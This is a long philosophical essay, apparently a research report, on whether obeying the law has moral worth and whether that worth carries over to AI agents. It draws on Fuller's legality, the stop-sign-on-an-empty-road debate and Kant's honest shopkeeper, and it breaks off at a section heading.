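# Does the moral value of legality carry over to AI systems that merely obey the law?

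## Fuller's legality and the question about agents that obey

The American legal philosopher Lon L. Fuller (1902–1978) used the word "legality" for an ideal of how to make and apply law, which most lawyers call the rule of law. Under this ideal, for example, a government publishes its rules and applies them as written. Fuller thought that a government that makes and applies law well achieves something of moral value beyond whatever good its particular laws do. His dispute with the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which began in 1958 with an exchange that covered the status of Nazi statutes, still shapes how legal philosophers argue about law and morality.

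The ideal binds lawgivers, who make the rules, and officials, who apply them for the state. Everyone else is a subject, whom the lawgiver expects to follow the rules. Does a subject who simply does what the law requires have any share in the value that Fuller saw in legality? The question now has practical importance because of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions and not only by producing text. Developers can try to build these agents to obey the law. If they succeed, other people may benefit a good deal from living among machines that act lawfully and predictably, but that benefit would not show that the machines' lawful conduct has any moral worth in itself.

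### Eight principles for those who govern

In *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised 1969), Fuller described law as the enterprise of "subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules" (p. 106). He explained the ideal through the failures of an invented king, Rex, who tries to reform his country's law and goes wrong in eight ways (pp. 33–38). Rex begins by deciding disputes case by case, with no discernible pattern. He then writes a code but keeps it secret. A later version makes it a crime to cough or sneeze in the king's presence. By the end, Rex has a respectable written code, but his judgments bear no relation to it.

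Each blunder, turned round, gives a principle. The page numbers are those of Fuller's own discussion:

1. Generality: the lawgiver must lay down rules, and not settle every case ad hoc (p. 46).
2. Promulgation: the lawgiver must publish the rules, or at least make them available to the people they bind (p. 49).
3. Prospectivity: the lawgiver must make rules for future conduct, and not abuse retroactive ones (p. 51).
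4. Clarity: the lawgiver must write rules that people can understand (p. 63).
5. Consistency: the lawgiver must not enact rules that contradict one another (p. 65).
6. Possibility: the lawgiver must not demand what subjects have no power to do (p. 70).
7. Constancy: the lawgiver must not change the rules so often that subjects cannot steer by them (p. 79).
8. Congruence: officials must apply the rules as the lawgiver announced them (p. 81).

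None of these can be reworded as a duty of the ordinary subject. A driver can break a speed limit, but he cannot make it retroactive or keep it secret. The blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), which lists Rex's failures, calls the subject the "affected party". The lawgiver must make the rules available to him and must not demand conduct beyond his powers. In a passage that DBx (2021) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek, Fuller extends the ideal beyond written rules and gives the government a further duty (p. 234). It must also respect the "justified expectations" it has created by how it handles matters that no announced rule covers.

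Legality comes in degrees, and every real government falls short of it somewhere. But Fuller held that a total failure on any one of the eight principles leaves no legal system at all, not merely a bad one (p. 39).

An AI system can be in the position of an official or of a subject. One that decides benefit claims for a ministry does an official's work, and the principle of congruence applies directly to its decisions, or at least to the people who deploy it. A delivery robot that has to keep to the pavement is in the position of a subject. Nothing on Fuller's list concerns what the robot does, so we would need a further argument to show that the value of legality extends to it.

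### Where the moral value lies

What that argument could be depends on why legality is valuable in the first place, and Fuller's readers have not agreed about this.

On the simplest reading, legality is valuable because it makes law effective. People can't follow rules they have never seen, so a lawgiver who wants results needs to publish them. Fuller gave this reading some support by discussing legality as a condition of efficacy (p. 155) and comparing his principles to the natural laws of carpentry (p. 96). But his carpenter wants the house to serve the people who live in it as well as to stay up.

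Other readers locate the value of legality in the relation between government and citizen. Bennett (2013), in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*, describes law on Fuller's view as an undertaking that can continue only while each side has grounds to expect something of the other. Fuller wrote of "interlocking responsibilities" that run from government to citizen and back (p. 216). He complained that legal positivists, the school to which Hart belonged, look at the lawgiver issuing a law and at the law's effect on the subject, but miss the interaction between the two (p. 193). In a passage that Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) quotes, Fuller denies that anyone could have a moral obligation to obey a secret, retroactive or unintelligible rule (p. 39). On this reading, a government that respects the eight principles does its part in a fair relationship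 with its citizens, and legality is valuable because that relationship is.

The third reading rests mainly on one page, where Fuller wrote that anyone who sets out to govern people by rules is committed to thinking that a human being "is, or can become, a responsible agent", someone who can understand and follow rules and must answer for his failures (p. 162). Every departure from legality is therefore "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent". For example, a court that convicts someone under a secret rule treats his power to choose as if it made no difference. Respect and effectiveness are different values, even where they require the same behaviour from a government, because a shepherd can steer a flock very effectively without considering what sheep understand. Bennett takes respect for autonomy to be the moral value that Fuller had in mind. Kristen Rundle, whose book *Forms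 Liberate* (2012) Bennett was reviewing, goes further and makes it the centre of Fuller's thought. On her account, there is no law without some real limit on the lawgiver's power in favour of the subject's agency.

Hart doubted that any of this amounted to a morality. He wrote in his review of Fuller's book that the eight principles are good craftsmanship for anyone who wants to guide conduct by rules, and that a carpenter's craft is the same whether he is making hospital beds or torturers' racks. Joseph Raz, a later positivist, compared legality to the sharpness of a knife, which makes it a better knife regardless of what its owner intends to cut.

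Bennett thinks textbooks usually misread Hart as having shown that legality is only a matter of efficiency. Hart objected to calling the principles "a morality", but that is compatible with thinking that a government does something morally valuable when it follows them. Elsewhere he seems to have thought this. He valued general rules because they let people predict the future, which he considered a powerful contribution to liberty and happiness. In an encyclopaedia article he wrote that legality helps the lawgiver by making people more likely to do as the law requires, and that it also gives the people whose freedom the law limits information and assurance with which to plan their lives. Bennett admits that his reading is unorthodox and that Hart's wording is ambiguous, but the passages he collects are hard to reconcile with the textbook version. He also counts Raz among the positivists who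 accept that compliance with the principles generally has moral value.

If Bennett is right, the remaining disagreement is about where legality's value comes from. For Hart it comes from liberty and happiness, and it can coexist with "very great iniquity" in what the laws command. For Fuller it is part of what governing by law means. These views have different implications for an obedient machine. If legality is good because it helps people to plan, a machine that keeps to the rules may well do some of the same good. But if legality is good because it honours beings who can answer for themselves, it matters a great deal what sort of thing is obeying.

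### Conformity, obedience and moral worth

"Obeying the law" covers several kinds of conduct. One is conformity, which means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason or for none. For example, fire codes commonly forbid people to store things on a shared staircase. A first-floor tenant who has never heard of the rule conforms to it if she leaves the stairs clear simply because she owns nothing bulky.

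A man on the second floor would happily leave his bicycle on the landing, but he carries it into his flat every evening because the code forbids him to leave it outside. He has never asked himself what the code is for. This is an example of obedience, which means doing what a rule requires because the rule requires it.

The woman on the third floor keeps her pram inside her flat because she has imagined her neighbours trying to get down the stairs through smoke. She would do this even if there were no fire code.

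The first two tenants merely obey, in the sense used here, because they conform or obey without understanding or caring about what the rule protects. This includes the first-floor tenant, even though she conforms without strictly obeying. But someone can act because the law requires it without merely obeying. A fire officer living in the block, for example, might keep the stairs clear because of the code and also know why the code exists.

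If there is a fire and everyone gets out, the neighbours have gained the same from the clear staircase whichever tenant one considers. This report uses "value for those affected" to mean what other people gain from conduct, whatever the agent's reasons. Moral worth is the credit an agent earns for a right act, and it depends on why the agent did it. Most people would give the third-floor tenant some credit and the first-floor tenant none. The man with the bicycle is harder to judge, and philosophers with theories of moral worth also disagree about people like him.

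The tenants' reasons for complying still matter indirectly to neighbours who care only about safe staircases, because those reasons help predict what each tenant will do next. If the council repeals the rule, the bicycle will be on the landing by the weekend. The first-floor tenant may one day buy a sofa that does not fit through her door and leave it on the landing. But these neighbours are interested in the reasons only as a guide to reliability, and an agent can be perfectly reliable without deserving any credit.

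### Three arguments that the value carries over

Each of the following arguments takes up something in Fuller and extends it to subjects. None of them is Fuller's own in this form. The first, from contribution, starts from what legality does for people:

1. Legality is valuable because it lets people know what the law requires and plan their lives by it.
2. People can plan by the law only if subjects mostly comply with it.
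3. Conduct on which a good depends shares in the value of that good.
4. So subjects' compliance shares in the value of legality.

This argument requires almost no assumptions about the agent. The first-floor tenant contributes, and so does an AI agent designed without any notion of law, provided that it reliably does what the rules require. But "shares in the value" then means very little, since rain shares in the value of a harvest in the same sense and nobody gives it credit. The argument supports the claim that compliance has value for those affected, but a defender who wants to show that it has moral worth must add something about the agent's reasons. Even the value for those affected may not extend to every act of compliance, because planning depends on most people complying most of the time, and one more act may add nothing.

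The argument becomes more demanding if law is valued for self-government rather than predictability. *The Practice of Fidelity to Law* describes a society with a legal system as one in which people apply the rules to their own conduct and have committed themselves to rules that hold for everyone. It contrasts this with a society in which officials manipulate people, even if the officials themselves conform to the rules. If the value of law lies in people applying rules to themselves, mere conformity does not contribute to it. People whose rulers controlled them with locks and barriers might never break a rule, but they would not be governing themselves. The defender must therefore choose between predictability, to which almost anything can contribute, and self-government, to which an agent can contribute only if it can take up a rule and apply it to itself.

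The argument from reciprocity treats compliance as a return for something received:

1. A government that makes and applies its rules well restrains itself for its subjects' benefit.
2. Subjects who benefit from this restraint owe the government fidelity to its rules.
3. Giving what one owes has moral value.
4. So subjects' obedience to such a government has moral value.

The word "fidelity" comes from Fuller. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his first reply to Hart, Fuller (1958) took Hart to be warning that loose thinking and talk could lead people to lose a "precious moral ideal", which Fuller named as fidelity to law. In the passage on justified expectations (p. 234), however, he demands fidelity from the government. The second premise extends this demand to subjects. The defender can appeal to Fuller's view that government and subjects have responsibilities to each other, but the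 step is still substantial, because people do not ordinarily acquire obligations to everyone who refrains from mistreating them.

If the step is sound, the agent has to be a party to the bargain, able to benefit from the government's restraint and to owe something in return. A woman with savings benefits when the tax authority cannot change last year's rates. It is hard to say what a delivery robot gains from prospective rules, though easy to say what its owner gains. But an AI agent normally acts for a principal, which is a person or body, so perhaps its compliance fulfils the principal's obligation, much as a standing order at the bank pays a tenant's rent. On this version, the fidelity belongs to the principal, and the robot is only the means by which the principal complies.

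On Fuller's terms, subjects have no moral obligation to obey secret or retroactive rules (p. 39), so a subject who owes fidelity on those terms must be able to tell whether the government is doing its part. An agent that would obey Rex as readily as a decent parliament is not obeying in return for anything. Either the agent or its principal needs some ability to judge lawgivers, which takes more than knowing the rules.

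The argument from agency builds on page 162, and on the thought that obeying a rule can be a way of answering someone who has addressed you as responsible:

1. A lawgiver who governs by rules addresses subjects as responsible agents, able to understand rules, to follow them and to answer for breaking them.
2. Legality has moral value because it respects those abilities.
3. A subject who understands a rule and governs her own conduct by it uses the abilities that legality respects.
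4. Using them in this way has worth of its own.
5. So obedience of this kind has worth of its own.

The fourth premise is the one Fuller does not supply. His page is about what a lawgiver owes to human dignity, and he gives no credit there to the subject who complies. Slighting an ability can be wrong even if not every use of it is admirable. Taking away someone's vote is an affront, for example, but nobody deserves praise for voting on a whim. The defender also needs a reason to think that compliance is the better response to the lawgiver, since someone who understands a rule, breaks it on principle and accepts the penalty has used the same abilities as someone who complies.

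This argument would establish the most, since its conclusion is about the conduct itself and not about what other people get from it. It also requires the most of the agent. It does not cover the first-floor tenant, who cannot respond to a rule she has never heard of. Fuller was writing about human beings, and "is, or can become" most naturally covers children who will grow into responsibility. The passage does not settle whether the phrase could also cover a machine. An AI agent may also have some of the abilities Fuller listed but not others. A system that reads a statute and changes its plan to fit arguably understands the rule and follows it, at least in a working sense. It is harder to show that the system is answerable. Fuller meant someone whom others can rightly call to account, and it is unclear what that would involve for a piece of software, beyond correcting it or taking action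 against its owner.

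## A stop sign on an empty road: whether obeying the law has value of its own

A woman driving in open country comes to a junction with a stop sign. She can see for miles, and there is no other car, cyclist, pedestrian, police officer or camera in sight. If she slows down, looks and drives on without stopping, she breaks the law, but she harms nobody and nobody will ever find out. Has she done anything wrong?

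Philosophers often use the example of a driver at a stop sign on an empty road when they discuss whether people have a duty to obey the law. The empty road removes most of the usual reasons to stop, such as safety, courtesy to other drivers and avoiding a fine, so any value left in stopping has to come from obeying the law as such. If a human driver achieves nothing of moral value by stopping there, no such value can carry over to a driverless car that stops at the same sign.

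### Content-independent duties

Philosophers agree that drivers should stop at a busy junction, but they dispute whether the law adds a reason of its own, one that would apply whatever the law required. Hart called such reasons content-independent. Promises are a familiar source of them. Someone who has promised to feed a neighbour's cat has a reason to feed it because she promised, and she would have had the same kind of reason to water the plants if she had promised that instead.

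Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, treats content-independence as a claim about what makes something a reason. If the law gives content-independent reasons, we have some reason to perform an act simply because the law requires it. He concedes that this does not set law apart, since a utilitarian gives the same role to maximising utility. On this account, a defender of the duty to obey has to identify some feature of law that counts in favour of whatever the law requires, including stopping at deserted junctions. Flanigan thinks law very plausibly has such features. He also recommends asking about reasons before duties, because a reason can be genuine even when something else outweighs it. The driver may therefore have had some reason to stop even if she was right to hurry a sick passenger to hospital.

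The answer matters for governments too. Dagger describes what he calls the standard account in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*. On this account, anyone who legitimately holds political authority has a right to rule, and that right entails that everyone subject to it has an obligation to obey.

### Smith's case against a general duty

In 1973 the philosopher M. B. E. Smith published an article on whether there is a prima facie obligation to obey the law, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He wanted to know whether the fact that the law requires something is ever enough by itself to create an obligation. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the article, *Smith, “Is There A Prima Facie Obligation to Obey the Law?”* (2012), distinguish this from the easier questions of whether illegality is evidence that an act is wrong and whether people sometimes ought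 to obey a particular law.

Any value that obeying the law has of its own is hard to isolate, because laws can also give people reasons to act by changing the consequences of what they do. A helmet law gives cyclists a new reason to wear helmets by threatening them with fines, and a law about which side of the road to use gives drivers a reason to use that side by getting everyone else onto it. The notes suggest a stop sign in the desert as a case in which the legal requirement might be the only reason to stop.

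Smith proposed two ways to measure the weight of an obligation. The first is to ask whether an act that violates only that obligation is seriously wrong. The second is to ask whether violating the obligation makes an already wrong act much worse. The duty to obey the law has little weight by either measure. Running a stop sign on an empty road, MIT OpenCourseWare's example, seems at most a minor wrong, and murder is hardly any worse for being illegal. Smith concluded that if the duty exists at all, we would do best to ignore it.

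Someone who believes in the duty to obey the law can object that the stop sign example assumes what it is meant to show, because he thinks driving through is wrong. But he would presumably agree that it is a small wrong, which is most of what Smith needs. Murder is a more questionable example. Illegality seems to be a large part of what is wrong with tax evasion, and a prison guard who locks someone in a cell would be doing something terrible if he had no legal authority. These cases show that law can change what morality requires, but they are weak evidence about the empty road, because the tax evader leaves other people to pay and the guard is an official whose powers come from the law.

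One might object that the driver could misjudge whether the road is empty, and that we have the rule because there would be many accidents if everyone obeyed only when they thought it best. Smith thought that such objections exaggerate how hard it is to judge. He added that, even if they are right, they show only that things might go best if people behaved as though they had a duty to obey. That supports a habit of stopping, but the habit is valuable because it prevents collisions.

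### Raz on what the law adds

Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, also denies that there is a general duty to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state. He starts from what he calls an apparent paradox, which is that the more just a law is, the more reason people have to conform to it and the less reason they have to obey it. Many of the most important laws in a just state require what people morally ought to do anyway. A decent person refrains from murder because of what murder is, and Raz writes that he would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrains out of a duty to obey the law.

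He admits that this overstates the point, because law sometimes creates moral duties. A worker whose tools could injure passers-by should follow the safety regulations if the government's experts know more about the danger than he does. Where barbecues have already damaged a beauty spot, one visitor achieves nothing by refraining, but a ban gives each visitor a reason to refrain because it gives the place a chance to recover. An opponent of nuclear power who lives under a fairly just government should not blockade a building site, because he would encourage others to coerce the government, which would weaken its ability to do good. These duties vary from person to person and never cover everything the law requires.

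None of Raz's cases resembles the empty junction. The driver knows better than the government whether the road is clear at that moment. Stopping does not help any wider scheme succeed, and driving on sets no example because nobody sees it.

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz argues that people who live under a decent legal system may come to respect it and treat its requirements as reasons, as part of feeling that the society is theirs. He compares this respect to friendship, which gives friends new reasons to act even though nobody has a duty to become friends. A driver who respects the law in this way expresses that respect by stopping at a sign on an empty road, but since nobody has a duty to feel it, a driver who doesn't can roll through without failing in a duty. If the value of stopping lies in expressing this respect, a car that has no attitude to the law expresses nothing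 of its own by braking, even if its designers meant something by it.

### Fairness, virtue and fidelity

The American political philosopher John Rawls defended the duty on grounds of fairness. He argued that people who benefit from a just cooperative scheme, and intend to go on benefiting, act unfairly if they refuse to follow its rules, provided that the scheme depends on nearly everyone's obedience and that obeying requires some sacrifice. They owe this obedience to the other participants, not to the government. Smith replied that disobedience which harms nobody cannot be unfair to anybody. This is open to question, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out. A fisherman who exceeds his quota by a few fish may do no detectable harm, but he still benefits from a healthy stock that others have preserved by limiting their own catch.

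The driver's position is different because she gains nothing when other people stop at empty junctions. She benefits when they stop while she is there, and she does the same for them. *Theory of Compliance*, a set of course notes from the University of Hong Kong, also holds that the principle of fairness does not apply to jaywalking in the middle of the night. It does apply, in the notes' example, to a businessman who appeals to strict legality to protect his business but wants the government to act arbitrarily against unpopular religions. The notes add that we morally ought to have the rule of law, but that this might not oblige each of us to obey it.

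Rawls later conceded that fair play might bind only officials, and he based ordinary citizens' obligation on a natural duty to support just institutions. But running a stop sign on an empty road does not threaten an institution, and as Smith pointed out, neither do most single acts of disobedience.

Obeying the law can be defended as a matter of character even if not every stop matters. In *The Virtue of Law-Abidance*, Edmundson (2006) observed that philosophers had steadily lost confidence in the duty to obey, even in nearly just states, and proposed an account of law-abidance as a virtue. This might explain why a good driver stops without deliberating, much as an honest person tells the truth without calculating.

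Edmundson contrasts law-abidance with obedience, which, according to Brownlee (2015) in *What's Virtuous About the Law*, he considers neither admirable nor good for the person who obeys. In an earlier article, *Legitimate Authority Without Political Obligation*, Edmundson (1998) argued that a general duty to obey the laws is dubious, but that a legitimate government's subjects have a general duty to cooperate when officials step in to deal with a particular dispute or violation. On this view, a driver who ignores a police officer waving her down at the junction does something wrong, while a driver who ignores the stop sign may not.

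This is awkward for anyone who hopes the virtue will carry over to a machine that merely obeys, since Edmundson declined to praise obedience. In *Political Authority, Moral Powers and the Intrinsic Value of Obedience*, Edmundson (2010) argues that if the state's authority is a moral power, as the state claims, then whoever justifies it has to show that obedience is valuable in itself. He thought fair play could not show this but an account based on virtue perhaps could, and he left that account for other work. Rogers (2018), in *Justice as Lawfulness*, has since argued that justice in individuals is logically prior to justice in institutions, and that we should understand it as a kind of lawfulness.

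Gerald Postema, an American philosopher of law, is more interested in what citizens owe one another. In *Law's Rule* (2022) he argues that law can rule only where a community's officials and ordinary members take responsibility for holding each other to account under it. He calls this fidelity, and it involves more than obeying the law. On this view, a driver who admits that she ran the sign and pays the fine may be more faithful to her fellow citizens than one who has never broken a rule but ignores it when powerful people do.

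In a draft paper, *When in Rome*, Valentini (2016) bases the duty to obey the law on respect. She argues that a society's norms, including its laws, exist because enough people accept them as binding, and that respect for those people requires us to follow the norms, so long as the norms are themselves compatible with respect for persons. This handles the empty-road case better than the appeal to fairness does, because a driver can disrespect people who are not there. It also makes the duty depend on what local people think. If everyone in the district slows down and rolls through empty junctions, and nobody minds, there may be no accepted norm that requires the driver to stop.

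### Whether an AI driver owes anything in return

If one of these defences works, the woman ought to stop. According to the argument from reciprocity, she would be stopping in return for the government's restraint in making and applying its traffic rules. Now suppose a driverless car with no passengers reaches the same sign.

The woman benefits a lot from the government's restraint, because she can find out what will get her fined and arrange her life to avoid it. The car's software also works better when the rules are clear and seldom change, because its engineers can build for them. But making something work better is different from benefiting it. Smooth asphalt makes tyres last longer, but the person who benefits is whoever pays for them.

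It is also unclear whether a government could wrong the car. If a legislature passed a law in June making it an offence to have stopped for less than five seconds in May, a driver convicted under it would have an obvious complaint. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents de facto subjects of law because their actions either comply with the law or violate it, but he notes that they lack legal personhood and standing to go to court. The penalties he lists include deregistering, modifying and destroying them. If the authorities deregistered the car under the June law, the owner would lose the use of it. The car itself would lose something only if it had interests of its own, and the way it drives doesn't show whether it does. A secret rule would raise the same difficulty. The car might well break it, since its engineers could not have prepared it for a rule they had never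 seen, and the people with a grievance would be those held responsible for the car.

Future AI systems might have interests and be able to answer for what they do. The argument from reciprocity could then apply to them, but it would also give the government obligations. The government would struggle to justify demanding fidelity from a machine while denying that anyone owed the machine published and prospective rules.

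For now the owner and the developer are much better candidates. Both benefit from stable rules, and both can complain of retroactive ones. But benefits alone may not create an obligation. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a woman's friend founds a successful start-up, buys a flat in New York with the proceeds and sometimes lets her use it. She does not owe the start-up an investment. To owe anything out of fairness, she would have to be a willing participant in the enterprise, and it is unclear whether citizens are willing participants in the state. A company that applies for a permit to run driverless cars on public roads is much more clearly a willing participant than someone who simply grew up in the state.

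The developer also cannot rely on Smith's reply that the disobedience is harmless. Unlike the woman, who makes one decision about one junction, the developer decides in advance how every car in the fleet will treat every junction that its sensors report as clear, and some of those reports will be wrong. A policy of rolling through therefore exposes other people to a risk that her single act did not. But this objection is about safety, and it would hold even if nobody owed the government anything.

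Competition makes it less clear that a company owes this debt. If rival companies let their cars roll through stop signs, complete more journeys and treat the occasional fine as a business cost, a company whose cars always stop is losing journeys to uphold a scheme that the others exploit. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* notes that the burden of complying is arguably unfair in such conditions, and that many accounts struggle to say whether a business must accept it. A company can have this grievance against its rivals, but its cars can't have it on their own account.

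So if anyone reciprocates toward the government when the car stops, it is the company, acting through the car. The comparison with a standing order at the bank fits less well as AI agents choose more of their own means. Kolt notes that it is difficult to hold a person vicariously liable (liable for what another does) when an AI agent acts autonomously. A developer that cannot foresee how its car will handle a junction can still show fidelity to the law, mostly by training and testing the car carefully.

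### Rule by law as a remedy for human limits

Even a machine that could owe something might have less use for law than people do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), the abstract of a lecture in a series on practical ethics and law, gives an argument for this:

1. Governing people by law is valuable because of some very general facts about them. They can retain and process only so much information, they are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrariness, and they find it hard to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers.
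2. Rules help people to work around these limits.
3. Agents that do not share the limits have less reason to value the rule of law.
4. Advanced AI systems do not share them.
5. So advanced AI systems have less reason to value the rule of law.

According to the abstract, AI may also let people overcome their own limits without relying on general rules, in which case the rule of law could become less valuable for them too.

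Human drivers misjudge speeds, overlook motorcycles and cannot negotiate with strangers while approaching a junction, so the law makes everybody stop at a stop sign every time. This wastes a little time on empty roads, but the rule is worthwhile given drivers' limits. Cars that could see everything and exchange messages about who goes first would not need the sign.

Several defences of obedience depend on the limits of people's knowledge. *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* argues that people have a duty to follow customary and common law because they know too little to do without its trial and error, which has discovered rules that help them live together peacefully. Hurd (2005), in *Law-Abiding Anarchist*, treats legal rules as a source of moral advice for people in doubt. Raz's worker follows the safety regulations because the experts' judgement is more reliable than his. In each case,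 an agent that knew more would have less reason to obey.

The argument assumes, however, that law is valuable only as a remedy for human limits. A ruler with perfect information and no favourites could direct each subject without any general rules, and might get excellent results. But on the reading of Fuller that stresses dignity, the ruler would still be treating his subjects as a shepherd treats a flock. If that reading is right, human limits explain why law is useful, but not all of its value.

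AI systems probably also have comparable limits, though perhaps different ones. Kolt expects developers to build many different agents on a few underlying models, so the agents' decisions could be highly correlated and share the same biases. For example, cars running the same software may all overlook something that only some human drivers would miss.

Even if the machines outgrew these limits, the people around them would not. A pedestrian cannot inspect a car's sensor readings or join in its exchange of messages, so she has to rely on a rule that she and the car both follow. Kolt describes how AI agents could produce new rules so fast that people would not know the current law, or set standards of care that no human could meet. The machines might manage well under such a system, but clarity, constancy and possibility would still matter because people would have to live under it too.

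This reply explains why the machine's compliance is valuable to the people it affects, and why an AI system should keep to rules that it does not need itself. It does not show that the compliance has any moral worth. The reply applies even at the empty junction, where no pedestrian is relying on the rule, because people also depend on the rule later, when they check how the car behaved. If a car is supposed to stop at every sign, an inspector can quickly see from its log whether it did. If the car stopped only when it judged stopping worthwhile, she would have to assess every exception, with the same limited information and attention that made general rules useful in the first place.

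## An honest shopkeeper: what gives an act moral worth

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price. The shopkeeper could easily overcharge a child who comes in alone and doesn't know what things should cost. He charges her what her parents would have paid because he knows that in a busy town a reputation for honest prices brings in trade. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it, because he does it only for his own advantage.

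If Kant is right, an agent can always do what law and morality require without its conduct having any moral worth. Merely obeying would then be good only for other people. Whether this holds for an AI system depends on what the shopkeeper lacks, and philosophers since Kant have disagreed about that.

### Acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty

Kant distinguishes three motives that could lead to the same fair price. The shopkeeper in his example charges fairly because he wants customers. Another might be too fond of his customers to cheat them. A third might charge fairly because he has a duty to. In Kant's view, only the third shopkeeper's conduct has moral worth. The American philosopher David Velleman sharpens the contrast with a shopkeeper who would prefer to shortchange his customers and gives correct change solely because cheating is forbidden.

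Many readers find Kant too hard on the affectionate shopkeeper. Kant is just as hard on a man who helps people in distress because he enjoys making them happy. Kant writes that this man deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem. If the man then loses his sympathy for others through grief, and goes on helping them because he ought to, his conduct has moral worth for the first time.

Kant objects to conformity without the right motive partly because it is unreliable. He calls it "contingent and precarious", because a motive unrelated to morality will sometimes lead to lawful acts but more often to unlawful ones. The shopkeeper, for example, may cheat the child once he has sold the business and is leaving town. But Kant would still deny moral worth to the shopkeeper's honesty if his interests always favoured it. He holds that moral worth does not lie in an act's effects, since other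 causes could have produced the same effects without the will of a rational being, as when a vending machine charges the child the same fixed price.

Kant later named the two sides of this contrast. In his *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, first published in 1797, an action has "legality" if it agrees with the law, whatever the motive, and "morality" if the idea of duty is also the motive. Fuller's legality is an ideal for lawgivers and officials, whereas any subject achieves Kant's by not breaking the law. "Conformity" is a safer word for what Kant meant, because someone who confused the two senses of legality could conclude that the shopkeeper, merely by conforming, shares in the value Fuller saw in it.

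Kant thought that legislators can demand only conformity. They compel people mainly through aversion to punishment, so they have to accept whatever motive produces the conduct. But he thought that legal duties also belong to morality. Courts can force people to keep their contracts, but if a woman keeps hers because she regards it as her duty, even when nobody could force her, she acts morally in his sense. So on Kant's view obeying the law can have moral worth, provided that the person sees what the law requires as something she morally ought to do. A settled habit of doing whatever the statutes require would not be enough.

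One recent interpretation has a surprising consequence for well-policed societies. *Morality, Legality, and Luck* (2025) argues that on Kant's theory people act from duty only when they reject something wrong that self-interest recommends. Suppose a state punishes every crime so severely and so reliably that crime never pays. Self-interest then never recommends breaking the law, so nobody has anything to reject, and obeying the law never has moral worth. Citizens can still have good wills, but they have no occasion to show them in obeying the law. This is a contestable reading, since a person might refuse to steal out of duty without having first noticed that stealing would pay. If it is correct, though, developers who trained an AI agent so thoroughly that it never even considered an unlawful plan would have removed the conditions for moral worth in the same way. (Whether credit requires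 a choice to disobey matters even more for a machine that physically prevents an offence.)

The chapter also argues that, for Kant, whether an act conforms to the law depends on its maxim, the principle the agent acts on, not on its consequences. On that strict view, a vending machine that charges a fair price does not even conform to the law, because its owner set the price and the machine has no principle of its own.

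### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Most later philosophers accept that moral worth depends on the agent's motive, but they disagree about which motive is required. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes two camps. One holds that the agent must act because the act is right, and the other that she must act because of the features that make it right. When a woman stops to help an injured cyclist, the first camp gives her moral credit if she was moved by the thought "I ought to help", and the second if she was moved by the thought "he's bleeding".

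In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) defends the second view. She describes two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on her accountant's advice. Like the tenants who keep the staircase clear, they do equal good but don't deserve equal praise. A utilitarian can say this as easily as a Kantian can, and Arpaly quotes John Stuart Mill making the same point.

Arpaly agrees with Kant about the shopkeeper, but she thinks his fair pricing would lack moral worth even if an invisible hand always made the profit motive lead to right acts. He would never cheat anybody, yet it would still seem to be an accident that he acts well. Arpaly compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superb novel. The reader's motive has nothing to do with what makes the novel good, just as the shopkeeper's motive has nothing to do with what makes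 fair pricing right. AI developers mostly aim at reliability, but if Arpaly is right, no degree of reliability is enough to give an AI system's acts moral worth.

On Arpaly's own account, an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it in response to the features that make it right, and she deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern that led her to act. Arpaly illustrates how praise varies with concern by comparing three benefactors. The first would go on helping people even while severely depressed, the second helps as long as nothing serious is troubling her, and the third gives when a charity happens to ring on a Sunday morning and her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but the third does not deserve much praise.

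Arpaly uses two cases to argue that wanting to do right is neither enough for moral worth nor necessary for it. In one, Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He is right that he shouldn't kill her, but his reason is her ethnicity, which is morally irrelevant, so he deserves no credit.

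The other case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and decides that he must be a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself through weeks of talking and travelling with him, without ever concluding that slavery is wrong. He helps because Jim is a person, and this is what makes helping right. So he deserves praise, although he is sure that he is doing wrong. Arpaly adds that Huck would deserve no praise if he had been moved by some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, because he would not have been acting for reasons at all.

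Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends the closely related view that an act is morally worthy when the reasons that motivate the agent coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act. She thinks this view poses a problem for utilitarianism. People who pull a child out of a river are seldom thinking about total happiness. If total happiness were what made the rescue right, they would be acting for the wrong reason and would deserve no credit, which is hard to believe.

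Paulina Sliwa belongs to the first camp. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016) she argues that a morally worthy act requires both a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the act is right. The knowledge requirement is meant to handle cases like Ron's, whose true belief about what he ought to do rests on a racist error and so arguably isn't knowledge. Huck is a harder case for her because he believes he is doing wrong. Anyone who accepts her account must either deny him credit or say that in some way he knows his act is right despite that belief.

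People who learn what is right from someone else can earn moral credit more easily on Sliwa's account than on Arpaly's. A new nurse may know that it would be wrong to discuss a patient with his brother because a colleague she has good reason to trust told her so. If she keeps quiet because she wants to do right, she meets Sliwa's requirements, even if she couldn't explain why the disclosure would be wrong. This could make it easier for an agent that takes its moral guidance from the law to act with moral worth.

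### Four reasons for not committing a fraud

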